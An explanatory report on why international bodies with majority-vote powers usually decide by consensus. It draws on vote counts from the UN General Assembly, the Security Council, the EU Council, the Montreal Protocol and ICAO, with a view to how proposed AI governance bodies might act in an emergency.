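# Why international bodies that may decide by majority vote usually decide by consensus, and what this means for AI decisions in a crisis

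## What is a majority power, and what does deciding by consensus mean?

A majority power is a legal right that lets some, but not all, members of an international body adopt a decision for the whole body. Many treaties and organisations include such powers, among them the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Trade Organization (WTO), the UN agencies for aviation and shipping, and the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals which damage the ozone layer. States seldom use these powers. Delegates usually decide by consensus, which means that they negotiate until nobody in the room formally objects, and the chair then declares the decision adopted. If states also leave majority powers unused in the international bodies proposed for artificial intelligence (AI), those powers may do little to speed up decisions in an emergency.

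Under the Montreal Protocol, for example, the parties may tighten the limits on a chemical by a two-thirds vote that binds all of them. The UN Environment Programme's *Article 2*, the text of the rule, allows a vote only when "all efforts at consensus have been exhausted". In September 2007 the parties, then 191, met in Montreal to consider phasing out hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), a family of chemicals common in refrigeration, more quickly. Many countries strongly supported the idea, but Kuwait thought it unrealistic, and China pointed to missing technologies and economic costs. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 17–21 September 2007* (2007), a closed group argued from Tuesday to Friday about money, base years and the size of the cuts. It reached a compromise on Friday evening that gave developing countries later base years in return for larger cuts. The full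 meeting adopted the text that night, and the Bulletin reported no vote.

### The rules, applied to ten states

Under unanimity, every member must consent, so one refusal defeats a proposal. Under consensus, a body adopts a proposal without a vote if no member present formally objects. A simple majority is more than half of the votes. A qualified majority is a higher share, such as two-thirds or 85 per cent, sometimes with a second condition. Weighted voting gives members different numbers of votes, and a body can combine it with any of these thresholds.

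Suppose ten states consider a proposal. Seven favour it, one opposes it, and two say nothing but would abstain if the chair called a vote. If votes are weighted, the opponent holds 46 votes and every other state holds six.

| Rule | Seven for, one against, two silent | The opponent falls silent too |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity of all members | Fails | Fails |
| Consensus | Fails | Adopted |
| Simple majority of votes cast | Adopted, 7 of 8 | Adopted, 7 of 7 |
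| Two-thirds of votes cast | Adopted, 7 of 8 | Adopted, 7 of 7 |
| 85 per cent of all members | Fails, 7 of 10 | Fails, 7 of 10 |
| Weighted voting, simple majority of votes cast | Fails, 42 to 46 | Adopted, 42 to 0 |

Whether a proposal passes can depend on whether the percentage is taken of all members or only of those that vote. Suppose seven of the ten states vote yes, one votes no and two abstain. With an 85 per cent threshold, the proposal fails if all members are counted (70 per cent) but passes if only voters are (87.5 per cent). Many treaties count only members "present and voting", which excludes abstainers. A second condition can stop a few states from passing a proposal when many abstain. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026) describes one in the rules for conferences that review the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear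 Weapons: two-thirds of the states voting must agree, and they must also make up a majority of the states taking part. If four of the ten states voted yes, one voted no and five abstained, the proposal would win 80 per cent of the votes but fail, because four is not a majority of ten.

### Why consensus is weaker than unanimity

*What Consensus?* (Gould, 2016), a draft study of 219 international organisations, quotes the UN legal office's definition of consensus: adoption "without formal objections and vote", even if some delegations have reservations about the substance. The WTO's definition is similar but counts only objections from members present. A member that is silent or absent therefore does not block a decision. In the ten-state example, the proposal passes by consensus with seven supporters once the opponent falls silent, whereas unanimity would still need the other three states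 to say yes.

A NATO dispute in 2003 shows how a member's absence can affect a decision by consensus. France, Germany and Belgium had objected to providing defence systems for Turkey ahead of a possible American attack on Iraq. *Decision making by consensus in international organizations as a form of negotiation* (Movsisyan, 2008) recounts how the United States took the question to a military committee on which France did not sit. Germany dropped its objection there, and Belgium, now alone, gave way as well.

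States can also allow a text to be adopted and then reject parts of it. In July 2025 a UN working group on the security of information technology adopted its final report by consensus. The United States did not object, but afterwards it dissociated itself from several paragraphs because they referred to gender and to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Ebo and Prizeman see a growing trend of such dissociations and warn that it may encourage states to pick only the parts of an agreement they like.

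A vote with no "no" votes does not always count as consensus. At a 2018 conference on small arms, all 98 states that voted on the final document supported it. Ebo and Prizeman do not treat this as consensus in the strict sense, because two states had objected to paragraphs on ammunition and the conference had settled those paragraphs by vote.

Gould quotes a textbook on international organisations in which the lawyer Jan Klabbers writes that there is "precious little difference" between unanimity and consensus. Klabbers is right when a state is present and determined to block a decision. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria formally objected to the draft Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus. Delegates debated whether overwhelming support could count as consensus, and the president ruled that it did not.

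Those three objections did not stop the treaty. Its supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which may decide by vote, and won there by 154 to 3, with 23 abstentions. A formal objection always prevents consensus, but it prevents the decision only if the supporters cannot or will not turn to a vote. If the members of a body with a majority power never call a vote, each member present has a veto in practice, whatever the body's treaty provides.

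The difference between consensus and unanimity matters most to states that only mildly dislike a proposal. Under unanimity they can block it by not voting for it, but under consensus they have to object openly, perhaps alone, and many will prefer to stay quiet. Ebo and Prizeman add that reluctant states can "hide behind" the one delegation that does object, so more states may oppose a proposal than openly object to it.

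The chair decides whether consensus exists, partly on a subjective sense of the meeting, according to InforMEA, a UN information service on environmental treaties. Normally the chair asks whether anyone objects and declares the matter decided if no one does. A few bodies have written looser definitions. Under the statute of the International Renewable Energy Agency, which Gould cites, consensus on matters of substance is achieved if no more than two members object. The ten-state proposal would pass "by consensus" under that rule despite an open objection.

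### Consensus as a way of negotiating and as an outcome

The word "consensus" also has two meanings, which Lockwood Payton (2010) separates in *Consensus Procedures in International Organizations*, drawing on a 1981 study by the political scientist Barry Buzan. Consensus as a process, which Buzan called active consensus, is a style of negotiation that aims at a text everyone can accept. Consensus as an outcome refers to whether members objected at the end of the meeting, and how many did. It takes the place of a formal vote.

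Buzan drew the idea from the UN conference on the law of the sea, which ran from 1973 to 1982. In 1974 its members made a "Gentleman's Agreement" not to vote on matters of substance until they had exhausted all efforts at consensus. They might therefore have to vote twice, first on whether those efforts had failed, which required a two-thirds majority, and then on the text. At first they relied on what Buzan called passive consensus, trusting that a general wish for success would bring compromise. Movsisyan, following Buzan, reports that delegations instead held out, hoping the other side would concede first, and by 1975 the talks had stalled.

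Active consensus requires somebody to build agreement. In an informal group around the Norwegian jurist Jens Evensen, the chair drafted a proposal, noted the criticisms raised in discussion, and came back with a compromise text for another round, repeating this until the members agreed.

The distinction affects what we can infer from a record of decisions. "Adopted by consensus" describes an outcome, which may follow a week of hard bargaining, as in Montreal in 2007, or a few seconds of silence over a routine budget line. Delegates may also negotiate for consensus in good faith for months and still vote at the end, as happened with the arms trade. A count of votes therefore measures how often bargaining failed to remove the last objection, or how often somebody wanted dissent on the record, but not how much bargaining took place.

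### Adoption, binding force and opt-outs

The power to adopt a text by majority does not by itself include the power to bind the minority. The General Assembly adopts resolutions by majority, but these are generally only recommendations. Its vote on the Arms Trade Treaty settled the treaty's wording, and each state then chose whether to join. Amendments to the Montreal Protocol similarly need ratification. When the parties met in 2007, only 132 of the 191 had ratified the 1999 amendment.

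Adjustments to the protocol, which change the limits on chemicals it already covers, have much greater force. According to the *Montreal Protocol Handbook*, the adjustments that the parties adopted in Copenhagen in November 1992 were binding on all parties and took effect the following September. No parliament had to approve them before they took effect.

Even a binding decision may come with an opt-out, a right to escape it by lodging an objection, a reservation or a notice of difference. For example, UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* provides for lists of products that contain ozone-depleting chemicals and bans imports of those products from countries outside the treaty, but the ban applies only to parties "that have not objected" to the list.

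If seven of the ten states in the example outvote the one, the effect on that state depends on the kind of decision. A recommendation gives it no new duty, and a treaty text binds it only if it joins. If the decision is binding but allows an opt-out, the state can avoid the duty by objecting within the time allowed. Only a binding decision with no opt-out obliges it to do what it voted against, and even then someone has to make it comply. With the other kinds of decision, a quick vote can leave the state whose conduct worried the majority free to carry on as before.

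### From unanimity to majority rule to consensus

Before the Second World War, unanimity was the most common voting rule in international organisations. It followed from the legal equality of states, since no group of states could impose a decision on another state. The League of Nations used this rule, and Lockwood Payton reports that legal scholars partly blamed it for the League's failure to resolve the conflicts it was created to resolve. After the war, the UN Charter let the General Assembly decide by simple or two-thirds majority, and the IMF and the World Bank adopted weighted voting.

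The UN grew from 51 member states in 1945 to 192 in 2006, according to Movsisyan, mostly through decolonisation and later through the collapse of the Soviet bloc. Developing countries came to make up more than two-thirds of the world's states, and wherever each state had one vote, they could outvote the industrial powers if they voted together.

The problem became acute at the law of the sea conference. Developing countries, organised as the Group of 77, wanted decisions by simple majority. The United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and the members of the European Economic Community wanted a more inclusive procedure. The Group of 77 had enough votes to impose its preference, but only a handful of countries had the means to mine the deep seabed, the most contentious issue, and they could stay out of any treaty they disliked. The Group of 77 accepted consensus rather than risk a treaty without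 the main maritime powers. Buzan, quoted by Lockwood Payton, attributed this to the "refusal of powerful minorities to negotiate under majority voting rules".

Lockwood Payton argues that states which expect to be outvoted will ask for consensus, whether they are powerful or weak. In the IMF and the World Bank, where weighted votes favour rich countries, she describes consensus as a concession to developing ones.

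Gould disputes the dates in this account. In her data, 27.2 per cent of organisations founded between 1945 and 1989 used consensus as their primary rule, compared with 60 per cent of those founded between 1990 and 2012. On these figures, the sharp rise came a generation after decolonisation. She also found no statistical link between United States membership and consensus, which counts against the view that great powers drove the change. But her figures sort organisations by founding date and classify their rules as of 2012. They are not designed to detect a change of habit inside an older body such as the General Assembly, whose members adopted consensus without changing the Charter's majority rules. Both accounts may well be right. Practice in existing bodies may have changed first, with the founding documents of new ones following after 1990.

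### Bodies with no majority power

Some of the best-known deadlocks in diplomacy occur in bodies that cannot vote on substance. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which the General Assembly explicitly mandated to work by consensus, has held no substantive negotiations for more than 25 years.

The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) reached the same position by default. Carbon Brief's *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations* explains that officials modelled its draft rules on earlier environmental treaties, and that draft rule 42 included a two-thirds vote as a last resort. At the first conference, in 1995, the parties could not agree on the rules. A later UNFCCC document records that they decided to apply the draft without rule 42, and UNFCCC's *Guide for Presiding Officers* (2017) shows that the rule was still excluded. GPPi's *Climate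 negotiations under scrutiny* (2025), a report from a Berlin research institute, judged a move to majority voting unlikely because the change would itself require consensus.

Climate talks have no majority power, so they are poor evidence about why states leave such powers unused. Bargaining also differs where a vote is possible. Lockwood Payton argues that states then negotiate in "the shadow of the vote", because they know that somebody could call one and can estimate who would win. A lone objector in the climate talks can therefore wait without the risk of being outvoted that it would face in the Montreal Protocol.

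## How often do bodies that may vote actually vote?

Lockwood Payton points out that nobody knows how members decide in practice at most of the roughly 450 international organisations in the standard academic list. Counts exist for a handful of bodies, and several of those counts have changed sharply since 2023. Writers often say that states "almost always" decide by consensus even where they may vote, but they usually base this on a few famous bodies.

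### What the founding charters provide

Lockwood Payton studied organisations' written voting rules rather than how often they voted. She looked for voting provisions in the original charters of more than 250 organisations created after 1943, and found reliable ones for 186. Of these, 68 provided only for unanimity and 102 had some form of majority or weighted voting. Her paper does not explain the remaining 16. Only 18 of the 102 charters also contained a written consensus procedure, nearly always an instruction to seek consensus first and vote if that failed. The 18 include the IMF, the World Bank and the WTO, as well as the physics laboratory CERN and the International Nickel Study Group.

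She used these data to test whether organisations founded by major powers are more likely to have consensus procedures. At least one major power was among the founders of 78 per cent of the 18 organisations, compared with 59 per cent of those that had a voting rule but no written consensus procedure. The difference is in the direction she expected, but 18 cases are few. Her test gives a probability of 0.12, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about one time in eight even if major powers made no difference. Researchers usually require that probability to be no more than one in twenty.

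The figure of 18 in 102 is also a poor guide to how bodies decide in practice, because members can adopt consensus without writing it into the charter. Members of the General Assembly did so, as did members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's forerunner.

### Recent counts from three bodies

The best recent figures on actual decisions cover the UN General Assembly, the UN Security Council and the Council of the European Union, where national ministers pass EU laws. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *UN General Assembly, 80th session* (2026) lists every resolution with its vote. *In Hindsight* (2026) is a review by Security Council Report, a research group that follows the Security Council. *EU Council consensus now below pre-Brexit levels*, by the consultancy EUmatrix, analyses over 1,700 decisions.

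| Body and period | Decisions without a vote or without dissent | Test of agreement | Do the decisions bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly, September 2025 to 20 May 2026 | 92 of 259 (36 per cent) | Members took no vote | Generally not |
| Security Council, 2014 to 2023 | 494 of 589 (84 per cent) | All 15 members voted yes | They can bind every UN member |
| Security Council, 2025 | 27 of 44 (61 per cent) | Same | Same |
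| Security Council, January to June 2026 | 8 of 14 (57 per cent) | Same | Same |
| EU Council, 2020 to 2022 | Over 70 per cent | Every government in favour | EU laws do |
| EU Council, early 2025 | Below 60 per cent | Same | Same |

The General Assembly's figure is surprising. In 2010 Lockwood Payton put the share of its resolutions adopted without a vote at roughly three-quarters. The later count stops four months before the end of the session, so it misses the weeks when the Assembly usually passes its peacekeeping budgets. In June 2025 the Assembly adopted more than a dozen texts on peacekeeping finance without a vote, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *UN General Assembly, 79th session* (2025). A similar batch in 2026 would raise the share by only a few points.

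Few of the 167 votes were close. In 105 of them no more than three states voted against, and in 36 exactly one did. For example, the Assembly created an International Coffee Day by 150 votes to 1, with one abstention. In December 2024 it adopted its annual resolution on cooperation among developing countries without a vote, but a year later it passed the successor text by 182 to 1. News Arena's *US voted against 90 pc UN resolutions in 2025* (2026), which relays a Japanese press report, points to the likely reason. If the report is right, a change in US policy accounts for much of the fall in consensus. Any member can ask for a vote, so a habit of consensus lasts only as long as no member asks for one.

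The habit of deciding without a vote has survived best where the Assembly has real power over its members. Its resolutions are mostly recommendations, although it can also create bodies that act, such as commissions of inquiry (Gaston, 2026, *General Assembly Engagement on Peace and Security in the 80th Session*). Its budget decisions, however, bind members, because the Charter obliges them to pay the share of expenses that the Assembly assigns them. Of the 21 resolutions from the budget committee on the Swiss list, 20 passed without a vote, including the whole programme budget for 2026. All 14 from the legal committee also passed without a vote, while all 41 from the economic committee went to a vote.

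The Assembly also outvotes large minorities, but on texts they are free to ignore. At least 50 states voted no in 11 of the 167 votes, on subjects such as sanctions and nuclear weapons. A resolution on the risks of using AI in the command of nuclear weapons passed by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, but it did not require any nuclear power to change anything.

The trend extends beyond routine texts. Gaston notes that the Assembly's July 2026 review of the UN's counter-terrorism strategy was the first not adopted by consensus since the strategy began in 2006.

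The Security Council votes on every resolution. A resolution passes with nine of 15 votes if none of the five permanent members votes no. Presidential statements and press statements, the Council's weaker instruments, need the agreement of all 15 members. As the Council became more divided, it produced less of all three, but the drop was larger for statements. It adopted 44 resolutions in 2025, about a quarter below the yearly average for 2014 to 2023. Both kinds of statement fell by more than 60 per cent. The Council issued eight presidential statements in 2025, down from an average of 22 a year between 2011 and 2020, and 34 press statements, down from an average of 88 a year between 2013 and 2022.

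Being able to pass resolutions without everyone's agreement probably helped members keep passing them. But the comparison with press statements is rough, because many resolutions renew peacekeeping missions that would otherwise lapse. This puts members under pressure to pass something, and they face no similar pressure to issue a press statement.

Most laws in the EU Council need a qualified majority of 55 per cent of the member states, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. EUmatrix attributes the high unanimity of 2020 to 2022 to the pandemic and the first phase of the war in Ukraine, when governments united behind common measures. Division returned with ordinary legislation, most sharply on budgets, the environment and migration. EUmatrix's *Voting analysis* found that 19 of the Council's 37 decisions in 2023 were divided. EUmatrix's *EU Council* (2026), which uses data to the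 end of 2025, found that unanimity was still trending downward and that a small group of governments, Hungary above all, accounted for a disproportionate share of the dissent.

Of the three bodies, the EU Council fits the pattern of consensus least well. Ministers now pass around four in ten laws with at least one government voting no or abstaining, even though the laws bind the governments that opposed them and courts enforce those laws. But von Ondarza and Stürzer (2024), in *The state of consensus in the EU*, studied the public votes since 2010 and found that larger groups of states are almost never outvoted.

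### Bodies that vote on contested questions

Some organisations vote whenever members disagree on a certain kind of question. Three of them differ in subject and design.

The parties to CITES, the convention on international trade in endangered species, vote at their conferences on which plants and animals to protect. Listing a species requires yes votes from two-thirds of the parties voting, not counting abstentions. At the conference in Samarkand in late 2025, delegates rejected a proposal to extend trade controls to all freshwater eels by 100 votes to 35.

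The Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has 35 members and decides most questions by simple majority. In June 2025 it voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in breach of its obligations under nuclear inspection agreements.

Under their treaty, members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) should seek consensus on matters of substance. If they fail, the chair postpones the vote for 24 hours and tries again to reach consensus. If that also fails, a two-thirds majority of those voting is enough. In November 2023, members voted 69 to 10 to recommend measures to keep certain chemicals and equipment from Syria. Another 45 states abstained, so just over half of those taking part supported the measures.

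Even these bodies settle much of their business without a vote. They vote on decisions for which consensus is less necessary or harder to reach.

One feature that can make divided votes more likely is the opt-out. A CITES listing takes effect 90 days after the conference, except for parties that enter a reservation. The other parties then treat a reserving party as a non-party for trade in that species. A state that loses the vote can therefore keep trading with other states outside the rule, so it has less reason to fight the listing and the majority has less reason to bargain for its consent. The International Whaling Commission, which also votes often, has a similar opt-out. But an opt-out does not by itself produce divided votes. States may give notice that their practices differ from international aviation standards, and the ICAO Council still tends to adopt those standards by unanimous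 roll call.

Whether a body votes also depends on how much room the question leaves for compromise. Delegates in Montreal in 2007 could trade dates against percentages until everyone had something. Parties deciding whether to list a species can soften the listing with exceptions or delays, but they have less to trade because the species must be either on the list or off it.

Findings about a single state leave even less room for compromise. The IAEA Board could hardly have found wording that recorded Iran's breach and that Iran's supporters would accept. If such findings required consensus, one board member friendly to the accused state could block them. Members accept a divided decision in these cases because the alternative is no decision.

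Elections are the last type. Unless the regional groups agree on a list beforehand, there may be more candidates than seats, and some candidates must lose. At the same 2023 conference that voted on Syria, Russia ran for a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council and lost.

CITES, the IAEA and the OPCW are on the list because they vote, so they cannot by themselves show that these explanations are right. A fair test would also need bodies with the same features whose members do not vote. The General Assembly's budget resolutions, which have the opposite features, are at least consistent with the explanations. They have no opt-out, they consist of sums that delegates can split, and they concern every member. Delegates nearly always settle them without a vote.

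### What a count of votes misses

The three rates in the table measure different things, and a body can look consensual or divided depending on the definition. The Security Council votes on every resolution, so its rate of consensus would be zero if consensus meant adoption without a vote. If it means a unanimous vote, the rate for 2025 is 61 per cent. If it meant only that no member voted against, the rate would be higher still, because the members unhappy with several of the year's most disputed texts abstained. These included five European members on a text about Ukraine in February, and China and Russia on the November resolution that endorsed the ceasefire plan for Gaza.

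The EU figures also depend on how abstentions are counted. SWP's *EU Council Monitor*, a dashboard from a German research institute, counts a decision as consensual if no state opposed it, even if some abstained. EUmatrix counts only unanimous decisions, so its rates are lower. The stricter test is arguably fairer, because the EU's threshold is a share of all member states, so an abstention hurts a proposal as much as a "no" vote.

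The statistics also count a text as agreed when states let it pass and then partly disown it, which overstates agreement. They understate agreement when a roll call in which everyone says yes is counted as a vote.

The largest gap in the data is proposals that never reached a decision. In the Security Council, such proposals do not lower the rate of unanimity. In spring 2026 Bahrain and the United States drafted a Council resolution on clearing mines from the Strait of Hormuz. According to Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2026), apparently 138 states had co-sponsored it by early May, but China and Russia had concerns and would probably have vetoed it, so the sponsors never put it to a vote. In the first half of that year members held no votes on drafts about Ukraine, Sudan or Myanmar.

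Sponsors in other bodies behave similarly. In the EU Council, the chair normally calls a vote only once a majority is certain. In the General Assembly, Sweden had steered a resolution on emergency aid that members had adopted by consensus for 33 years. When two delegations proposed amendments in the 80th session, the text's chief negotiator withdrew it, the United Nations reported. A count of adopted resolutions leaves out that text, even though consensus on it had broken down.

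Counting resolutions also gives each the same weight. The Assembly's resolution on International Coffee Day, which went to a vote, counts as much as the UN's budget for 2026, which was adopted by consensus.

### How far the generalisation holds

Members of the General Assembly now vote on most resolutions, and dissent in the Security Council and the EU Council is common and growing, so it is too strong to say that any of the three bodies in the table almost always decides by consensus. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that states seldom use a majority vote to impose a binding rule, without an opt-out, on a large group of opponents. When large groups are outvoted in the General Assembly, the vote is on a recommendation, and votes in the EU Council usually defeat only a few governments. The main exceptions are findings against a single state, which was never going to consent.

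The narrower claim still covers the decisions that would matter most in an emergency, such as an order to all members to halt an activity. But it is based on a small sample of closely studied organisations. There is no comparable evidence for the hundreds of others, so we don't know how often their members vote.

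## How do the ozone treaty and the aviation convention change binding rules?

The Montreal Protocol is a good test of that claim, because its parties may tighten one another's limits by vote and none can opt out. By contrast, under the 1944 Chicago Convention on International Civil Aviation, a council of 40 states votes on technical standards for all 193 members of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), but any member may give notice that its own rules differ.

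### Adjusting the limits on a chemical

Article 2(9) of the treaty, the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), sets out the procedure for adjusting the limits on chemicals it already covers:

1. The parties work from the assessments that panels of experts prepare on the science, the environmental effects, and the technology and cost of replacing each chemical.
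2. The secretariat sends any proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
3. At the meeting, the parties make every effort to reach consensus.
4. If those efforts fail, the parties may vote as a last resort. The proposal needs two-thirds of the parties present and voting. It also needs a majority of the developing countries that vote and a majority of the other parties that vote.
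5. The UN Secretary-General notifies all parties of the decision. Six months after that notice the adjustment binds every party, including any that voted against it, unless the decision itself sets a different date.

The treaty calls the developing countries "Article 5 parties", after the article that gives them extra time to comply.

Article 2(9) does not say who decides that the parties have exhausted their efforts at consensus. Under UNEP's *Rules of procedure for meetings of the Conference of the Parties*, the president of the meeting rules on points of order, and a simple majority of those voting can overturn the ruling. A determined majority could therefore probably force a vote. Any party may also demand a secret ballot, which would let states vote against their allies without being identified.

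### How many states can block an adjustment?

In the original 1987 text, the two-thirds majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. A few large consumers could therefore block a proposal, however many states supported it. In the London Amendment of 1990, the parties replaced this requirement with the two separate majorities. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, notes that the change made it easier to act without the consent of some important states.

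Birmpili (2018), in *Montreal Protocol at 30*, counted 197 parties, and Palestine has joined since. The European Union is one of the 198 but has no vote of its own. Either it casts its member states' votes or they vote themselves. That leaves 197 votes, 148 for developing countries and 49 for the rest. If every state voted, the thresholds would be as follows.

| Condition | Votes in the group | "Yes" votes needed | "No" votes that block |
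|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of all states | 197 | 132 | 66 |
| Majority of developing countries | 148 | 75 | 74 |
| Majority of other states | 49 | 25 | 25 |

The smallest group that can block an adjustment is therefore 25 developed states, which hold about 13 per cent of the votes. All 27 EU members are in the developed group, so the EU could block any adjustment by itself. No single state, including the United States and China, could block one alone.

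Developing countries acting alone would need 66 "no" votes to block a proposal. With full attendance, the requirement for a separate majority among them gives them no extra protection, because the 74 "no" votes needed to prevent that majority would already deny the proposal its overall two-thirds. The requirement matters only when fewer than about 100 developing countries vote.

Abstentions can make the blocking group even smaller, because a state that abstains counts as not voting. If 19 of the 49 developed states abstained, 15 of the remaining 30 could block the proposal.

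### Why the 2016 deal on HFCs needed ratification

The parties cannot use an adjustment to add a new chemical to the treaty. They need an amendment, which they may also adopt by a two-thirds vote, but which binds only the states that ratify it. In October 2016, in Kigali, they agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which industry had adopted as replacements for the banned chemicals. HFCs do not damage the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. The treaty did not yet cover them, so the parties needed an amendment. According to Birmpili, the deal took six years of discussion and one year of formal negotiation. The amendment then needed 20 ratifications, and it took effect in January 2019.

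HFCs are now on the treaty's list of controlled substances, so the parties can tighten the limits on them by adjustment. Presumably such an adjustment would bind only the states that have ratified the Kigali Amendment, because the others have not accepted any limits on HFCs.

A state that refuses an amendment faces trade restrictions. Since the London Amendment, the ozone treaty's bans on trade with non-parties have also applied to any state that has not accepted the controls on the chemical in question.

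The parties used both procedures at their meeting in Montreal in September 1997. The *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1997) set deadlines of 2005 for developed countries and 2015 for developing countries to stop using the pesticide methyl bromide, with exceptions for critical uses. The adjustments took effect on 5 June 1998. The amendment from the same meeting, which among other things created a licensing system for trade, had to wait for ratification. DeSombre reports that by September 1999 only 24 of the treaty's 170 parties had ratified the amendment.

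A note in a published copy of the 1997 decisions does not fit this account. It reads "not in force for the United States", without an explanation. Article 2(9) contains no such exemption, so the note may refer to the amendment, which appears in the same document.

### Have the parties ever voted on an adjustment?

UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings: London (1990), Copenhagen (1992), Vienna (1995), Montreal (1997), Beijing (1999), Montreal again (2007) and Quito (2018). Some changed the treaty a great deal. The 1987 text required developed countries to halve their consumption of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by 1999. In 1990 the parties moved that deadline forward to 1995 and added a complete phase-out by 2000. In 1992 they moved the phase-out forward to 1996.

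The parties probably adopted all of these adjustments without a vote. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported no vote in 2007, and DeSombre mentions none in her account of how the parties tightened the schedules in the 1990s, although she stresses that adjustments bind states that did not vote for them. But neither source says that the parties have never voted, and confirming that they have not would require the official reports of the other meetings.

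What the parties did when they could not agree is better evidence. In Nairobi in November 2003, they disagreed about how much methyl bromide developed countries could keep using for critical purposes after the 2005 deadline. These exemptions are not adjustments, but the parties could still have decided them by a two-thirds vote, which the rules of procedure allow on any matter of substance. Instead, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, they took the unprecedented step of calling an extraordinary meeting. At that meeting, in March 2004, they reached a compromise that covered only 2005. Later that year they failed to finish work on the exemptions for 2006 and called another extra meeting, which took place in July 2005.

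At the parties' meeting in Dakar in December 2005, the European Community proposed an adjustment to the methyl bromide schedule for developing countries. The parties treated this proposal the same way and put off the discussion.

These cases suggest that the parties preferred a delay of several months to a vote, but they don't show that a vote would have succeeded. In the dispute over exemptions, the supporters of a text may have lacked a two-thirds majority, and the European Community may have known that most developing countries opposed its proposal.

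### The 2007 agreement on HCFCs

The agreement of September 2007 to phase out HCFCs faster is the best-documented adjustment. Before that, developed countries had until 2030 to end their consumption and developing countries had until 2040. Governments submitted six proposals for earlier dates: one each from the United States, Mauritania, Mauritius and Micronesia, one from Argentina and Brazil, and one from Iceland, Norway and Switzerland.

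Money was the hardest issue. The treaty's Multilateral Fund pays the extra costs that developing countries face in complying, and Argentina and Brazil wanted a legal link between that funding and the new dates. Japan was willing to maintain contributions but not increase them. The parties also disagreed about the baseline, the level of use from which they would measure each country's cuts. The United States proposed 2008–2009, while many developing countries wanted 2009–2010 or later. A later baseline suited countries whose use was still growing, because it gave them a higher starting point.

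Under the final text, developed countries had to cut their use by 75 per cent by 2010 and 90 per cent by 2015, and end it by 2020. Developing countries had to freeze their use in 2013 at its average level for 2009 and 2010. They then had to cut it by 10 per cent by 2015, 35 per cent by 2020 and 67.5 per cent by 2025, and end it by 2030. Both groups could keep using small amounts for another ten years to service existing equipment. The parties also agreed that the fund's resources would be "stable and sufficient" to meet all the extra costs.

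The doubters also won a concession. Kuwait, which had called a faster phase-out unrealistic, proposed a study of alternatives to HCFCs in developing countries. The parties adopted a version of the proposal the same evening, with particular attention to refrigeration and air conditioning in difficult climates. China repeated that the new dates would be economically hard to meet but said it was committed to meeting them.

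To win a vote on the faster phase-out, its supporters would have needed a majority of the developing countries voting. Several of those countries, including Brazil and Colombia, had said that a faster phase-out depended on adequate funding, so a vote on the dates alone might well have failed. Including the funding made a vote unnecessary.

### How long an adjustment takes

The parties adopted the first adjustments in London on 29 June 1990. The *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) took effect on 7 March 1991, 251 days later. That included a six-month wait after the official notice, which implies the notice went out in early September. The 1997 adjustments took slightly longer. The UN Secretary-General issued the notice on 5 December, 79 days after the meeting ended, and they took effect six months later.

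The proposal must also reach the parties six months before the meeting. If the parties keep to the standard periods, it therefore takes at least a year from then until the new limits bind anyone, and it took more than 14 months in 1990 and 1997. The parties can shorten the waiting period after the decision by writing an earlier date into it, but Article 2(9) provides no way to shorten the six months before the meeting.

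An extraordinary meeting does not solve this problem, because an adjustment proposed there would still need six months' notice. The meeting itself must take place within 90 days once a third of the parties support a party's request for it, provided they do so within six months of the request. In 2007 the parties bargained over HCFCs for five days, so a vote on the first morning would have saved less than a week out of a year or more. A vote would save much more time in a deadlock like the one over methyl bromide, which delayed the parties by four months the first time and seven the second.

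### How ICAO adopts aviation standards

ICAO's technical standards are in annexes to the Chicago Convention, which cover matters such as pilots' licences, the operation of aircraft, and noise. Under Article 90 of the convention, the ICAO Council adopts or changes an annex by a two-thirds vote of its members and then sends the text to all member states. The change takes effect after three months, or a longer period if the Council sets one, unless a majority of member states register disapproval before then.

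A change needs the votes of two-thirds of the whole Council, not just of the members that vote. The Council grew from 36 to 40 seats in 2026, so that now means 27 votes rather than 24. Once the Council has adopted a new standard, it is hard to stop, because 97 of the 193 member states would have to object. A state that does nothing counts as accepting the standard, much as under the tacit acceptance procedure in shipping.

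Article 38 then lets a state depart from a standard if it finds the standard impracticable to follow or decides to keep a different rule, but the state must notify ICAO of the difference. When the Council changes an existing standard, a state that will not change its own rules must give notice within 60 days of the change's adoption. ICAO then informs all the other members. The state remains a full member, and the standard continues to apply to everyone else. The main exception is over the high seas, where Article 12 applies ICAO's rules of the air to all aircraft, so a state cannot substitute its own.

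DeSombre writes that most treaties either let a commission make rules that states may opt out of or require states to ratify every change. She contrasts these with the ozone treaty, the Montreal Protocol. Adjustments to it do not need ratification, and states cannot opt out of them.

### Unanimous votes on standards

ICAO's Council votes on the organization's standards and records the result, which is typically unanimous, though people sometimes describe the standards as the product of consensus. ICAO's *Council*, a summary of the Council's session in early 2017, gives two examples. The Council adopted Amendment 174 to Annex 1, on personnel licensing, by 35 votes to none, with no abstentions and one member absent. The amendment concerned groups of states that automatically accept one another's pilot licences under common rules. All 36 members voted for a change to Annex 6 meant to help airlines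 track their aircraft in normal operation.

Two votes are a small sample, and both were on technical subjects. But the procedure makes unanimity easy. The Air Navigation Commission, a body of technical experts, reviews each proposal before it reaches the Council, which leaves time to deal with objections. The right to file a difference also gives a government less reason to vote no.

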